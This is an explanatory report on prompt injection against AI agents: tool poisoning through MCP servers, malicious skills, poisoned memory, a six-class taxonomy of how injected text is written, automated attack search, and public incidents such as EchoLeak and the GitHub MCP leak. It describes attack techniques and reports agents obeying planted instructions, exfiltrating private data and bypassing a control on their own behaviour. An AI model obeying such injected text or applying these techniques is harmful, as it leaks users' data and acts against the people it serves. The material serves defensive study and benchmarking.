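A model needs a list of the available tools before it can choose one. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is the usual way to provide that list. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month.

Under MCP, the host is the application the user sees, and servers are programs that offer tools, such as searching a calendar or converting currencies. The host runs a client for each server. If the clerk's assistant uses a currency converter, the exchange goes roughly as follows.

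1. The client asks the server which tools it offers.
2. The server replies with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and a list of the inputs the tool needs, with a description of each.
3. The assistant copies all this into the context window.
4. The clerk asks for the invoice total in euros. The model picks the converter on the strength of its description and generates a call.
5. The client passes the call to the server, and the assistant adds the server's reply to the context window.

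*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) identifies three places where a malicious server can insert text: the tool's description, the descriptions of its inputs, and the reply. Researchers call an attack through these fields tool poisoning. The protocol doesn't limit the length or content of a description. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) traces the weakness to the design of step 4, in which the model chooses tools by reading free text. Anyone who can write that text can influence the model's decisions without altering any code.

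Tool descriptions reach the model before the user has asked for anything. The security firm Trail of Bits pointed out in *Jumping the line* (2025) that the server supplying them can therefore manipulate a model that never uses its tools. For example, if a clerk's assistant is connected to a currency converter, the model reads the converter's description in every session, even when all the invoices are in the local currency.

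A server written in good faith can also carry an attack. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) notes that tools typically fetch data from external sources and return a free-form result. A calendar server with an accurate description will still return the text of a stranger's invitation, including any instructions injected into it. Vetting servers helps against malicious authors but doesn't stop attacks that arrive in the data a server fetches.

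Anyone can publish a server, so an attacker only needs to get a user to install it. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) cites an earlier study of 1,899 open-source servers, which found tool poisoning problems in 5.5% of them. *Exposed by Design* (2026) examined servers on the open internet and found that about 92% of those it audited had no OAuth layer, the usual way to control who can use a service. It also found that 42% of confirmed servers disappeared between measurements about three days apart. This turnover suggests that many of these servers are quick experiments that nobody has reviewed, though missing access control doesn't make a server malicious.

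The NSA says that a server the user approved at installation can often change its capabilities or its access to data later without new approval. In one demonstration the NSA describes, a malicious server presented a harmless description at installation and replaced it after the second use.

A framework, the ready-made code that connects a model to its tools, could check tool descriptions before passing them on, but Shaikh and Montaruli found no deliberate defence in the code of the 12 setups they tested. Eleven were frameworks and one was a direct connection to OpenAI's interface. The researchers ran the same 45 attack scenarios on 18 models through these setups. In nine core frameworks, between 23% and 26% of attacks succeeded, a difference that chance could explain. The rate varied far more between models, from 0.4% to 49.7%. Two frameworks blocked some attacks by accident. One of them,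 for example, rejects a second tool with the same name as an existing one. The researchers filed five reports with four vendors, who rejected them all.

Users routinely connect several Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers at once, which creates risks that no single server has. A post on the MCP blog (2026) uses Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. A calendar server may provide only the untrusted content, and a file server only the private data. According to the post, the risk therefore belongs to the session as a whole. MCP lets servers label their tools, for example as read-only, but an untrusted server can label its tools falsely, so the labels are only hints.

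The Model Context Protocol specification (2025) allows tools to return images and audio as well as text, and a computer-use agent works largely from pictures of the screen. If a model can read a sign in a photograph or follow speech in a recording, whoever made the sign or the recording can write to its context window. Wang and colleagues found three papers that used images in this way. A filter that inspects only text would not detect such an injection, although one that first transcribed the image or recording might.

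### Skills

A skill is a folder containing a file of plain-language instructions, and often some scripts, that teaches an agent how to do a particular job. An accounting firm might write one for processing invoices, or download one that somebody else has written. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Not Mention This to the User* that a skill's scripts run on the user's own computer, typically with all of the user's privileges and little or no confirmation, whereas an MCP server's code runs on a separately administered machine.

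Skills are also a harder case for instruction-data separation than invoices, because a skill consists of instructions that the user installed for the agent to follow. Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would still have to decide which of the skill's instructions go beyond what the user wanted. *Skill-Inject* (2026), a set of test attacks, reflects this difficulty by including 41 injections that may be legitimate or harmful depending on the context, alongside 30 that no agent should ever carry out.

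Skills spread through public registries. In January 2026, about three months after Anthropic introduced the format, Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from the two largest registries, neither of which vetted its listings. They searched the skills for 14 suspicious patterns and found 4,287 matches. They ran these in isolated containers with fake credentials as bait, then manually reviewed those that misbehaved. They confirmed that 157 were malicious, and the registries removed them all.

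That is about one skill in 600, but the researchers may have missed some malicious skills, because they did not run the other 94,093 and stopped each test after 60 seconds. The figure also includes attacks that are not prompt injection. Liu and colleagues found that malicious skills tended either to steal credentials through code or to manipulate the agent through written instructions, and only the second method is prompt injection. Many of the 157 were ordinary malware whose scripts stole passwords. A single actor was responsible for 54% of the confirmed cases, so the total could change a lot with one attacker's activity. *MalSkillBench* (2026) cites higher figures for another marketplace, where the security firm Snyk found 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills and one campaign reportedly uploaded 1,184 malicious skills.

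### Memory

Many assistants keep notes between sessions so users don't have to repeat themselves. Some notes are files of standing instructions, which coding agents load automatically at the start of a session. Others are short facts about the user, which the model saves with a memory tool or which a separate program extracts from conversations.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe the process with two equations. Let M be the stored memories and U the user's input in today's session, which consists of a request q and a document d. W is the process that writes memories, R the process that retrieves them, and G the model that produces the response. After today's session, the memory is

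M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

and in a later session with a new input U′, the response is

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′)).

The document d is part of U but not of U′. If it caused W to store something, however, its influence remains in M′. Suppose the supplier's invoice had got the clerk's assistant to save a rule to send a copy of every invoice to the outside address. Next month the clerk opens a harmless invoice from a different supplier, and the assistant retrieves the rule and sends the copy. A filter that checks the new invoice will find nothing, and deleting the old invoice will not remove the saved rule.

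The rule may also gain authority once it is in memory. It was a stranger's text in the invoice, but now it sits among the user's own preferences, and the assistant may treat it as one of them. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) compares this with cross-site scripting, an attack that runs the attacker's code in other people's browsers. In the "reflected" version, the code runs only when a victim sends a particular request, while in the "stored" version, the website saves the code and serves it to everyone who loads the page.

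A note can lose its source without any attack. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 350 pairs of conversation histories. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim, for instance that the user lives in Seattle. In one the user stated it, and in the other it came from a source that could not authorise later action, such as a third party's report. Seven models then turned the histories into memories, each using seven sets of instructions based on common memory systems. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some unauthorised claims became memories that implied more authority than their source had. The exception stored none of those claims. On average the combinations stored 26% of the unauthorised claims, and about two thirds of the stored claims had gained authority in this way.

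Zhan and colleagues call this authority collapse, and they tested whether it affects what agents do. When they gave agents memories with no record of their source, the agents took the unauthorised action in 50% of cases. In a test of the whole process, from conversation to action, labelling each memory with its authority reduced such actions from 16.9% to zero, while the agents' success on legitimate requests stayed at about 40%. This is good evidence that the missing source caused the errors, although the low success rate means the agents often failed to act at all.

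Researchers disagree about how easily an outsider can get text into memory. Gadgil and colleagues rarely managed to make coding agents overwrite their own instruction files, but they tried only briefly, and agents seem to treat those files as privileged. Pulipaka and colleagues attacked systems built to save facts about the user, using an automated search to improve their attacks, and got GPT-5.5 to store false memories in up to 99.8% of attempts. Success also depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored the attacker's memory in only 15 of 200 attempts to influence later actions.

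A model that refuses to obey a malicious rule in a file may still leave the rule there. Gadgil and colleagues planted rules in the memory files of two coding agents and ran each test ten times. Claude Opus 4.7 never followed a rule to add code that exposed the user's private key, but in the tests that continued over several sessions it left the rule in the file every time. Anyone who later switched to a weaker model would still be exposed. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the rule in six of ten first sessions and in all ten later ones, apparently because finding its own earlier code in the project made it less likely to treat the rule as suspicious. GPT-5.2 did not follow a planted instruction to install an outdated package with known security holes, but it copied the instruction from a notes file into the main instruction file, the most trusted one in the workspace. Ten runs are too few for precise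 rates, but the copying shows that an agent can itself give injected text more authority.

### Nine ways in which attacks differ

Defenders need to know more than the channel through which injected text arrives. Chang and colleagues, at Microsoft and two universities, classify indirect injections along nine dimensions, considering the injected text together with the user's task and the system. They include a dimension only if it captures a distinction that no other dimension does and affects which defences work or what those defences need to observe.

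| Dimension | The question | What it changes for a defender |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | Does the system class the source as trusted or untrusted? | Limits on untrusted text do not stop an attack that arrives from a trusted source. |
| Fragmentation | Is the attack in one piece or several? | A filter that checks each input separately can pass pieces that do harm only together. |
| Visibility | Can the user see the text in the normal view? | Human review works only if the reviewer sees everything the model receives. |
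| Interpretability | Can a reviewer understand the text without translating or decoding it? | The model may understand a language or code that the reviewer or filter does not. |
| Conditionality | Does the instruction apply only if some condition holds? | A defence that tries the agent out on a substitute task may never meet the condition. |
| Change to the agent's state | Is the attack meant to alter memory, skills or settings? | Removing the original text is not enough. The defender has to control what the agent stores and reuses. |
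| Relation to the topic | Does the attack concern the subject of the user's task? | Restricting the agent to planned actions can block an unrelated request, but not a false total in an invoice summary. |
| Intended effect | Does the attack change which actions the agent takes, or only their content? | A check on the names and order of tool calls will miss an expected payment to the wrong account. |
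| Completion of the original task | Does the attacker want the user's task to succeed? | A correct result does not prove that nothing else happened. |

The sentence in the clerk's invoice is easy to classify on most of these. It comes from an untrusted source, in one piece, and the clerk could read and understand it. It has no condition and does not change the assistant's memory. It adds an action, and the clerk still gets the summary. It is less clear whether the sentence is on-topic, because it concerns the invoice but sending is not part of summarising. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the answer depends on how broadly one reads the user's task, and suggest that developers decide this for their own applications.

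The dimensions describe what the attacker intended, so an attack keeps its labels even if it fails. They do not rank attacks by difficulty. For example, web page text that browsers do not display is hidden from a person but visible to a filter that reads the page's source.

Some of the dimensions affect one another. An attack that changes the agent's memory can also change the attack's source label, because the instruction it stores may come back as trusted text. A condition can make an attack on-topic if the instruction takes effect only when the user raises a certain subject. An attack that changes only the content of an action, and lets the task appear complete, can pass checks on both the agent's actions and its result.

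Chang and colleagues tried to show that such differences matter in practice. They took 40 attacks from AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks, that had all failed against GPT-5.6-Luna, and rewrote each one to be conditional, on-topic and aimed only at content. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks succeeded. The success rate could only rise, since none of the originals had worked. The researchers also changed three properties at once, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them. Still, the test shows that resisting one set of attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist another, and existing benchmarks leave some combinations of properties untested.

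Chang and colleagues suggest adding the medium to the list for agents that take in images or audio, and propagation for teams of agents. Shaikh and Montaruli cite an experiment by Cohen and colleagues in which an injection spread from one AI application to another without any user clicking anything.

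## How is injected text written to be obeyed?

The clerk's assistant may act on the sentence a stranger put in the invoice or just report it, depending partly on the wording. An attacker who wants a copy sent to an outside address could write a bare command, disguise it as a message from the system, or add an official-sounding reason.

PIAtlas, a taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis published in October 2026, classifies injected texts only by their construction, meaning how the attacker has written them to make the model comply. It separates construction from the request (what the attacker wants done) and the delivery. An attacker can change the delivery by moving a text from an email to a web page, or change the request by asking for a payroll file instead of an invoice, and keep the same construction.

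### Six decisions and six classes

Damianakis and Psounis held the request fixed and described six decisions a model has to make before it acts on an instruction in its context window. They started from these decisions rather than by sorting known attacks into groups.

1. The model reads the text.
2. It attributes the text to a source.
3. It recognises the text as an instruction and ranks it against the instructions it already has.
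4. It weighs the reasons given for complying.
5. It judges the request within a situation.
6. It chooses the form of its response.

Each decision depends on a different part of the text, and an attacker can change that part without changing the request. There is therefore one class of attack for each part, six in all. The classes divide into 34 techniques, which take 131 forms in published examples.

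Instruction manipulation changes the instruction itself. The attacker may give a plain order, cancel earlier instructions, present the order as a step in the user's own task, or mark it as important. This works because vendors train models to follow instructions, and because models separate instructions from data only weakly. The sentence in the clerk's invoice, which simply asks for a copy, belongs only to this class. One kind of defence against it trains the model to rank instructions by their source, and another looks for signs that the model has drifted from the user's task.

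Structural spoofing disguises where injected text comes from. The attacker formats it to look like part of the conversation's structure, such as a role marker, an earlier turn or the result of a tool call. Training teaches models to trust that format, and Ye and colleagues found that models infer roles largely from how text looks. Applications can defend against this by marking where untrusted text begins and ends, or by passing it in a separate field. This protection is incomplete. Damianakis and Psounis cite work in which fake control markers inside a tool's output overrode the role hierarchy that some defences depend on.

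Obfuscation makes the text harder to inspect while keeping its meaning. The attacker may encode it, misspell it, translate it, split it into pieces or bury it in irrelevant material. The model can often still read the result, but filters mostly check plain English, and adversarial training (training on examples of attacks) includes few encoded or reworded texts. Defenders can decode and normalise text before checking it, or flag text that is statistically unusual. Obfuscation fits the scheme less neatly than the other classes do, because Damianakis and Psounis accept a technique only if it acts on the model and not on a detector, and much of the benefit of disguising a text comes from getting past a detector.

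Social engineering uses ordinary prose to give the model a reason to comply. The writer may claim authority, plead distress, set a deadline, offer a respectable purpose or say that everyone else has agreed. Models learn from human writing, in which people often give in to this kind of pressure, and later training makes the models cooperative. One defence is to train models to resist persuasion. Another is to verify the claim outside the prompt. For example, the firm's software could look up whether a supplier is entitled to copies, so that the wording of the invoice doesn't affect the decision.

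In scenario framing, the attacker changes the setting of a request by giving the model a new role, a story, a game or a supposed test environment. Vendors train a model's rules mainly in the setting of an assistant talking to a user, so a different setting can weaken those rules, and models are good at role-play. Vendors can defend against this by training the model to behave the same way in any setting and by limiting the personas it will adopt.

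Output coercion restricts the form of the reply. The injected text may require a certain opening, demand a format with no room for objections, or forbid the model to refuse or ask for clarification. Because each token depends on the ones before it, a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. Defences against output coercion mostly work on the output. A classifier can check the reply, software can reject replies that don't fit the expected format, and vendors can restrict who may write the beginning of a reply.

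Close cases are classified by which part of the text the words change. A claim of authority is structural spoofing if it is made through a fake role marker and social engineering if it is made in a sentence. Giving the model a persona is scenario framing, but pretending to be the user's manager is social engineering. Forging what the assistant has already said counts as spoofing, while dictating what it says next counts as output coercion. Hiding ordinary text on a web page from human readers is a matter of delivery, but invisible characters that reach the model are obfuscation.

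The classes apply to stretches of text within an attack, so one attack can combine several. For the same reason, some attacks that people have proposed as new kinds fit the existing classes. An attack that escalates over many turns uses social engineering in each turn, because it builds on what the model has already agreed to. A forged record of the model's own reasoning is structural spoofing.

### Is six the right number?

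Damianakis and Psounis call the division into six parts a heuristic approximation. They argue that each part of the text can change while the other five stay the same, and that finer divisions only describe how a part changes, which the techniques cover. OpenAI's Model Spec also gives guidance on five of the six decisions, all except how the text is read. Damianakis and Psounis accept that other counts are possible. For example, social engineering could reasonably be merged with scenario framing, though that would lose the difference between a reason to comply and a changed situation.

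They also set conditions for changing the number of classes. A new class must work through a part of the text that no existing class covers, not fit as a technique within an existing class, recur in at least three independent sources or incidents, and require a different kind of defence. Two classes should merge if models turn out to process the parts of the text they work through in a single decision.

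The merging rule may prove important because the six decisions describe behaviour and are not based on measurements inside a model. Ye and colleagues' results on style suggest that a claim of authority in prose might act on the same internal signal as a fake role marker. If it does, structural spoofing and social engineering may be less distinct inside a model than they are in the text. PIAtlas classifies only text, so it cannot show whether this is the case.

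### Building and checking the taxonomy

To test the scheme on real material, Damianakis and Psounis merged 20 public datasets of attack instructions released between 2022 and 2026. Removing exact duplicates reduced the total from 868,374 records to 444,498. About 94% of the collection comes from three sets of competition and game entries, so it is less varied than its size suggests. In these, people tried to extract a secret from a chatbot or to hijack an email assistant. Most entries failed, and some were not attacks.

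Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 labelled only 8,663 records, in two groups. One group has 4,663 templates from 13 benchmarks, where a template is an attack with its specific request replaced by a placeholder. The other is a random sample of 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a defended email assistant. The model followed written rules and had to quote the words that justified each label. More than 99.5% of these quotations appeared word for word in the record.

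Damianakis then labelled 300 of the records without seeing the model's labels or knowing which dataset each record came from. The paper measures agreement with a score that penalises both missing and extra labels:

F = 2b / (2b + m + h)

Here b is the number of labels that both the model and the human gave, m the number that only the model gave, and h the number that only the human gave. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. The scores were 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques, but they include credit for partial matches. The model and the human chose exactly the same set of classes for 87% of records and exactly the same set of techniques for 56%. The model somewhat overused the labels for social engineering (142 records against the human's 131) and obfuscation (110 against 100).

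This is good evidence that the model applied the classes as Damianakis would have, but weaker evidence that the classes are clear to other people, because the only human labeller was one of the taxonomy's two authors. A second person working from the same rules might have disagreed with both the labeller and the model. The researchers also didn't test a labelling model from another family.

In a test that does not rely on these labels, Damianakis and Psounis compared PIAtlas with 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes, covering both prompt injection and jailbreaking, and tried to place all 1,488 of their categories. They matched 779 to at least one of the six classes, found none that required a seventh, and set aside the other 709 as describing something else, such as the attacker's goal or the channel.

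The comparison shows that the scheme is broad, but it was not a strict test. The same two people decided which categories were about construction and which class each belonged in. The rules also make a misfit unlikely, because every injection gives an instruction, and any text that fits no other class goes into instruction manipulation. A seventh kind of attack could already be in that class, labelled as a plain command. Attacks that contain no instruction would be a harder test.

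Damianakis and Psounis also checked whether attacks with the same construction resemble one another as text. They used an encoder, a model that turns a text into a vector, and had an algorithm sort the 4,663 templates into 33 clusters without seeing the labels. They scored how well the clusters matched the taxonomy on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The clusters scored 0.36 when the encoder had no special instructions and 0.51 when it was told to represent a text's rhetorical strategy and ignore its topic. Grouping the templates by benchmark scored 0.40, so the instructed encoder had picked up something about construction beyond the differences between datasets.

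Those habits still had a large effect. Within a benchmark, two templates with identical techniques shared a cluster 48% of the time, compared with 9% for templates whose techniques differed. Across benchmarks, templates with identical techniques shared a cluster only 0.2% of the time, compared with 4.8% for random pairs. Damianakis and Psounis hope that testers can search for new attacks class by class instead of making small changes to old ones, but they have not yet shown that this finds attacks faster.

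### What public attacks contain

The table gives the share of the 4,663 benchmark templates in each class. The shares add up to more than 100% because a template can belong to several classes. Damianakis and Psounis calculated the last column by taking the model's figure and adding the average difference between the human's labels and the model's on the checked records, weighted to reflect the full set.

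| Class | Techniques in the class | Share by the model's labels | Corrected share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 7 | 99.2% | 99.2% (97.8–100) |
| Structural spoofing | 5 | 35.3% | 33.8% (30.9–36.2) |
| Social engineering | 7 | 29.5% | 27.5% (24.6–29.6) |
| Scenario framing | 4 | 13.6% | 13.1% (11.2–14.7) |
| Output coercion | 3 | 8.4% | 7.9% (6.1–9.5) |
| Obfuscation | 8 | 5.4% | 4.6% (2.1–6.6) |

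About 38% of the templates have a single class, another 38% have two, and none has more than five. Instruction manipulation is usually one of the classes, most often alongside structural spoofing (1,633 templates) or social engineering (1,360). Obfuscation and output coercion almost never appear alone, presumably because a disguise or a required format still needs an accompanying instruction.

The intervals account for labelling mistakes but not for the choice of datasets, which matters more. Agent Security Bench alone supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 templates. These 2,000 combine five wordings with 400 tool names, and almost none contain social engineering. Without that benchmark, the share of templates with social engineering would rise from about 30% to about 52%, and the share with a single class would fall from 38% to about 22%. The share with one or two classes would fall from 77% to about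 59%, still a majority. The mix was different again in LLMail-Inject, where attackers faced live defences.

The uneven mix limits what a benchmark score can show. Four benchmarks that researchers often use to test defences for agents, including AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, each cover only two to four of the six classes, and none has a template with scenario framing. A defence could do well on all of them without facing an attack that changes the model's role. Only two of the 13 sources cover all six classes with genuine injections, and they are small, with 154 and 20 templates. Damianakis and Psounis recommend that every benchmark report its share of each class, so that readers can see what it leaves out.

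A class can be rare in these datasets and still be dangerous, since the shares reflect what dataset makers chose to write. Damianakis and Psounis instead examined 13 real incidents that became public between 2024 and 2026. All 13 used instruction manipulation, and none needed more than three classes. Only one depended on obfuscation, though a second used it in a variant. Many of the attacks used plain text and were inventive only in how they delivered it. These incidents may not be typical, since all were publicly disclosed and most involved systems connected to tools.

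In *AttackEval*, Jackson Wang (2026) tried to rank ten kinds of attack by how dangerous they are, using 25 handwritten prompts for each. Against the strongest defence, obfuscated prompts did best, succeeding 76% of the time, while prompts that gave the model a persona succeeded 12% of the time. However, an attack counted as successful if it got past a filter, whether or not a model would then have obeyed it, so every kind of attack scored 100% when there was no filter.

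The rates also look unreliable. The number of obfuscated prompts that got through rose from 18 to 19 out of 25 when Wang added the strongest filter to the weaker ones, which should be impossible if each filter adds to the last. The paper's highest figure, 97.6% for a combination of two kinds of attack, is not a measurement. It comes from a formula:

P(A and B combined) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A)·P(B) + ε

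P(A) and P(B) are the success rates of the two kinds used separately. The first three terms give the chance that at least one succeeds if the two are independent, and ε is a bonus of 0.04 to 0.14 that Wang assumed. For the highest-scoring pair, the first three terms come to about 87%, and the assumed bonus adds the other 11 points.

Incident counts are also a poor measure of how dangerous prompt injection is overall. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that relatively few cases are on record, although prompt injection still tops OWASP's list. That ranking is a judgement about risk, which also depends on how much harm an attack could do and how hard it is to prevent.

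### Handwritten attacks and automated search

Attacks can also be classified by how the injected text is produced, as Wang and colleagues did in February 2026 with the 37 attack papers in their survey.

| How the attack text is produced | Papers |
|---|---|
| **Heuristic methods** | **23** |
| People write it by hand | 16 |
| A language model writes it, following general guidance | 3 |
| The attacker puts it into an unusual encoding or file structure | 4 |
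| **Automated search** | **14** |
| The search uses the inside of a model | 6 |
| The search uses only a model's responses | 8 |

A heuristic attack starts from an idea about which instructions models tend to obey, such as recent or authoritative-sounding ones. A person can test such an idea on a commercial chatbot without special access. Writing variations by hand is slow, so some researchers have a language model write them.

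Attackers can treat writing injected text as an optimisation problem and automate the search. A program tries candidate texts, measures how close each comes to achieving the attacker's objective, and uses the results to choose what to try next. The attacker does not need to know why a text works, and the text the program finds may make no sense to a person.

In practice, search methods differ mainly in the access they need. The six papers in the first group assume that the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A program can use these to calculate how a change to the text would affect the output. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep those of their main models private. An attacker could run the search on an open model and try the result on a closed one, but it may not work there.

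The methods in the second group of eight papers don't need the model's weights. The program only has to submit texts and get back the model's reply, a score, or some other feedback, such as whether the attack worked. This is closer to what an outsider can do against a commercial product, but it can take many attempts, which the vendor may notice or limit. In indirect injection, the attacker may also be unable to see what the victim's assistant did. The attacker could test on a copy of the application instead, if they know enough about it to build one.

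Wang and colleagues' main concern is that researchers still evaluate defences mostly on handwritten templates, even though automated search accounts for 14 of the 37 papers. A defence that recognises familiar human phrasing may do well on those templates but fail against text produced by a search. Filters for statistically unusual text might catch a meaningless string, but some searches are designed to evade them.

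These counts of papers show what researchers study, not what attackers use. The collection is also based on a broad definition of prompt injection. Two of the 16 papers on handwritten attacks involve tampering with a model's training, which is different from writing text for a finished model to read. The collection ends in October 2025, but more recent work still uses automated search, including Pulipaka and colleagues' attacks on assistants' memories.

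In PIAtlas, Damianakis and Psounis classify a text by its form, whoever or whatever wrote it. A meaningless string from a search counts as obfuscation, but a search can also produce fluent prose, which might belong to any class. A defender needs to know the class to help choose a defence, and the method of production to judge how much effort and access the attacker would need to find another text if that defence works.

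### How NIST, OWASP and MITRE sort attacks

Security teams are more likely to use the lists that standards bodies and industry groups publish, and these mostly sort attacks by something other than wording. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, first groups attacks on generative AI by the attacker's objective: disrupting a service, making it work against its purpose, obtaining private information, or getting round restrictions on misuse. It then groups them by what the attacker has to control. Direct injection needs only the ability to send queries to the model, while indirect injection needs control of a resource that the model will read, such as a web page. The same kind of attack can appear several times because it can serve several objectives.

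According to Damianakis and Psounis's comparison, OWASP's 2026 entry on prompt injection describes an attack by the surface it arrives through, how it spreads, and how its text is encoded. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS groups techniques by tactic, meaning their purpose within a larger attack, such as gaining access or removing data. The lists are meant to be used together, and OWASP (2026) maps its risks to both NIST's framework and ATLAS.

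The sentence in the clerk's invoice shows how much the schemes differ:

| Scheme | How it would describe the sentence |
|---|---|
| NIST | An indirect injection that obtains private information through control of a resource |
| OWASP | Plain text that arrives in a tool's output and acts once, without spreading |
| MITRE ATLAS | An indirect injection, followed by exfiltration through an agent's tool |
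| Wang and colleagues | A handwritten template |
| Damianakis and Psounis | Instruction manipulation, in the form of a plain command |

All five descriptions are correct, but they suit different jobs. NIST's helps an organisation decide what to protect and from whom. OWASP's shows a developer which input to check, and MITRE's helps an investigator reconstruct an attack that took several steps. None of those three would help someone training a model to resist injections decide which kinds of wording to include.

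Schemes that do cover wording often differ in how they classify it. The paper on HackAPrompt, a 2023 competition, lists 29 techniques but has no class for social engineering. Another scheme lists 40 persuasion techniques from social science, and PIAtlas puts all of them under social engineering. Jackson Wang groups personas with encodings, treating both as changes to a text's surface, and groups fiction with emotional appeals. Damianakis and Psounis put both personas and fiction under scenario framing.

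Damianakis and Psounis examined 29 classification schemes in detail and found that only eight had a category for structural spoofing, fewer than for any other class. ATLAS has one, for false entries planted in a document store. NIST and OWASP have none, although OWASP's advice on defences mentions attackers who imitate the marks an application uses to show where text came from. A team that took its test cases only from the NIST or OWASP categories could easily leave out fake role markers and forged tool results, even though about a third of the benchmark templates use some form of structural spoofing.

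## What harm has prompt injection done in deployed systems?

Security researchers have used prompt injection to get private messages, source code and customer records out of commercial products, and to run commands on other people's computers. Vendors have fixed most of the flaws the researchers reported. Public reports describe only a few attempts by criminals. Thousands of web pages contain injected instructions, but hardly any of those instructions are meant to obtain private data.

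### How an obeyed instruction does harm

The clerk's assistant is a confused deputy because the supplier, who isn't allowed to send email from the firm, tricked it into using its own permission to do so. When the assistant sends a copy to the outside address, the mail software checks only the assistant's permission.

The textbook example of a confused deputy is a compiler, a program that turns source code into software, on a shared computer. The compiler has permission to write to the machine's billing file because it records charges there. Users don't have that permission, but they can choose which file the compiler writes its output to. If a user names the billing file, the compiler overwrites it. The system allows this because it checks only the compiler's permissions.

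Programmers can fix this by attaching the user's authority to the request, so that the compiler opens the output file with the user's permissions. An AI assistant has no easy equivalent, because a tool call looks the same whether the clerk's request or the supplier's sentence prompted it.

Willison (2025) set out three conditions for data theft in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. The clerk's assistant meets all three. It could not leak the invoice to a stranger if it could write only to colleagues, and a stranger could not tell it to leak anything if it read only the clerk's own text.

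The way out is the hardest of the three to recognise because many kinds of tool can provide it. Willison points out that any tool that makes a web request, loads an image or offers the user a link can carry stolen data away. Sometimes the software around the model sends the data. Chang and colleagues describe an attack in which a spreadsheet contained injected text and the user asked a command-line assistant about one customer. The assistant printed specially formatted output without calling any tool to send data, and the terminal program that displayed the output made a network request containing data from other customers' rows.

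By June 2025, Willison had listed 17 products in which this kind of theft had worked, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. Vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route through which data left the product. That stops the theft, but the model is still just as likely to obey injected text, so a new feature that opens another route can bring the problem back. No vendor can close the routes for a user who combines one company's calendar tool with another company's file tool.

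The three conditions apply mainly to data theft. An agent that reads untrusted content and can pay bills, delete files or run programs can do damage without leaking any private data.

### Flaws that researchers found

EchoLeak, which became public in June 2025, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. The attacker sent an email containing injected text. When the recipient later asked Copilot a question, the retrieval system could pick up that email along with internal material, and the injected text then led Copilot to send private data out. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) and Damianakis and Psounis both describe it as a zero-click attack, meaning the victim did not have to open a link or an attachment. Microsoft fixed the flaw, listed in the public vulnerability catalogue as CVE-2025-32711,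 on its own servers.

Restricting where a system can send data works only while someone maintains the restrictions. In July 2025, researchers attacked Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for customer-service and sales agents, by putting injected text in a web form for sales enquiries. Salesforce had a list of approved domains for outgoing data, but Brodt and colleagues report that one of them had expired, so an attacker could buy it for $5 and receive customer records there.

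The leak through GitHub's MCP server was harder to fix, because every step in it was something users want an agent to do. GitHub hosts public and private software projects, and anyone can file an issue, usually a bug report, on a public one. In the attack that Chang and colleagues describe, an issue that looked like an ordinary request for a fix contained the injected text. The project's owner asked an agent to deal with the issue. The agent read information from the owner's private projects and published it on the public project in a pull request, a proposed change that anyone could read.

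This server alone met all three of Willison's conditions. Removing the agent's access to issues, private code or pull requests would have made it much less useful. Confining each session to a single project would prevent this leak, but some tasks span several projects. The request was also on-topic in Chang and colleagues' sense because it arrived through the work the user had asked for, so the owner had little reason to be suspicious while the agent was running.

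A memory attack also targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot. The user asked for a summary of what seemed to be an ordinary document about Albert Einstein. Copilot summarized it correctly and asked whether the summary had helped. Any reply, positive or negative, made Copilot save a malicious instruction in its memory. That instruction influenced later conversations, including responses that contained the user's secrets.

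Some defences fix an agent's plan before it reads anything untrusted, so that a document cannot add steps. Brodt and colleagues explain that attackers get round this by writing instructions that take effect only at the user's next message, when the agent makes a new plan. The injected step then seems to follow from something the user said.

A flaw in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant separate from Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker run commands on a programmer's computer. The attacker could place the injected text in source code, an issue or a web page. The text led the assistant to bypass a control on its own behaviour, and the change persisted after the session ended. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, released a fix for the flaw, CVE-2025-53773, in August 2025.

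Brodt and colleagues consider this kind of outcome, called remote code execution, the most severe. Once attackers can run their own programs on a machine, they no longer need the language model. In similar attacks on Devin, a coding agent, and on an Anthropic model that operated a computer, researchers used the injection only to install conventional malware, which then received commands as such malware usually does.

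ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (October 2026) summarised research by the security firm Zenity on AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running companies' AI agents. Zenity's researchers injected text into one publicly accessible agent and got it to reveal its access credentials. With those credentials, they could reach every other AgentCore agent in the same customer account and region. They could read private conversations, copy source code, take stored passwords and alter the agents' memories.

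The injection compromised one agent. The rest of the damage happened because default permissions let each agent read, change and delete the others. With narrower defaults, the injection would still have compromised the first agent but would not have spread to the others.

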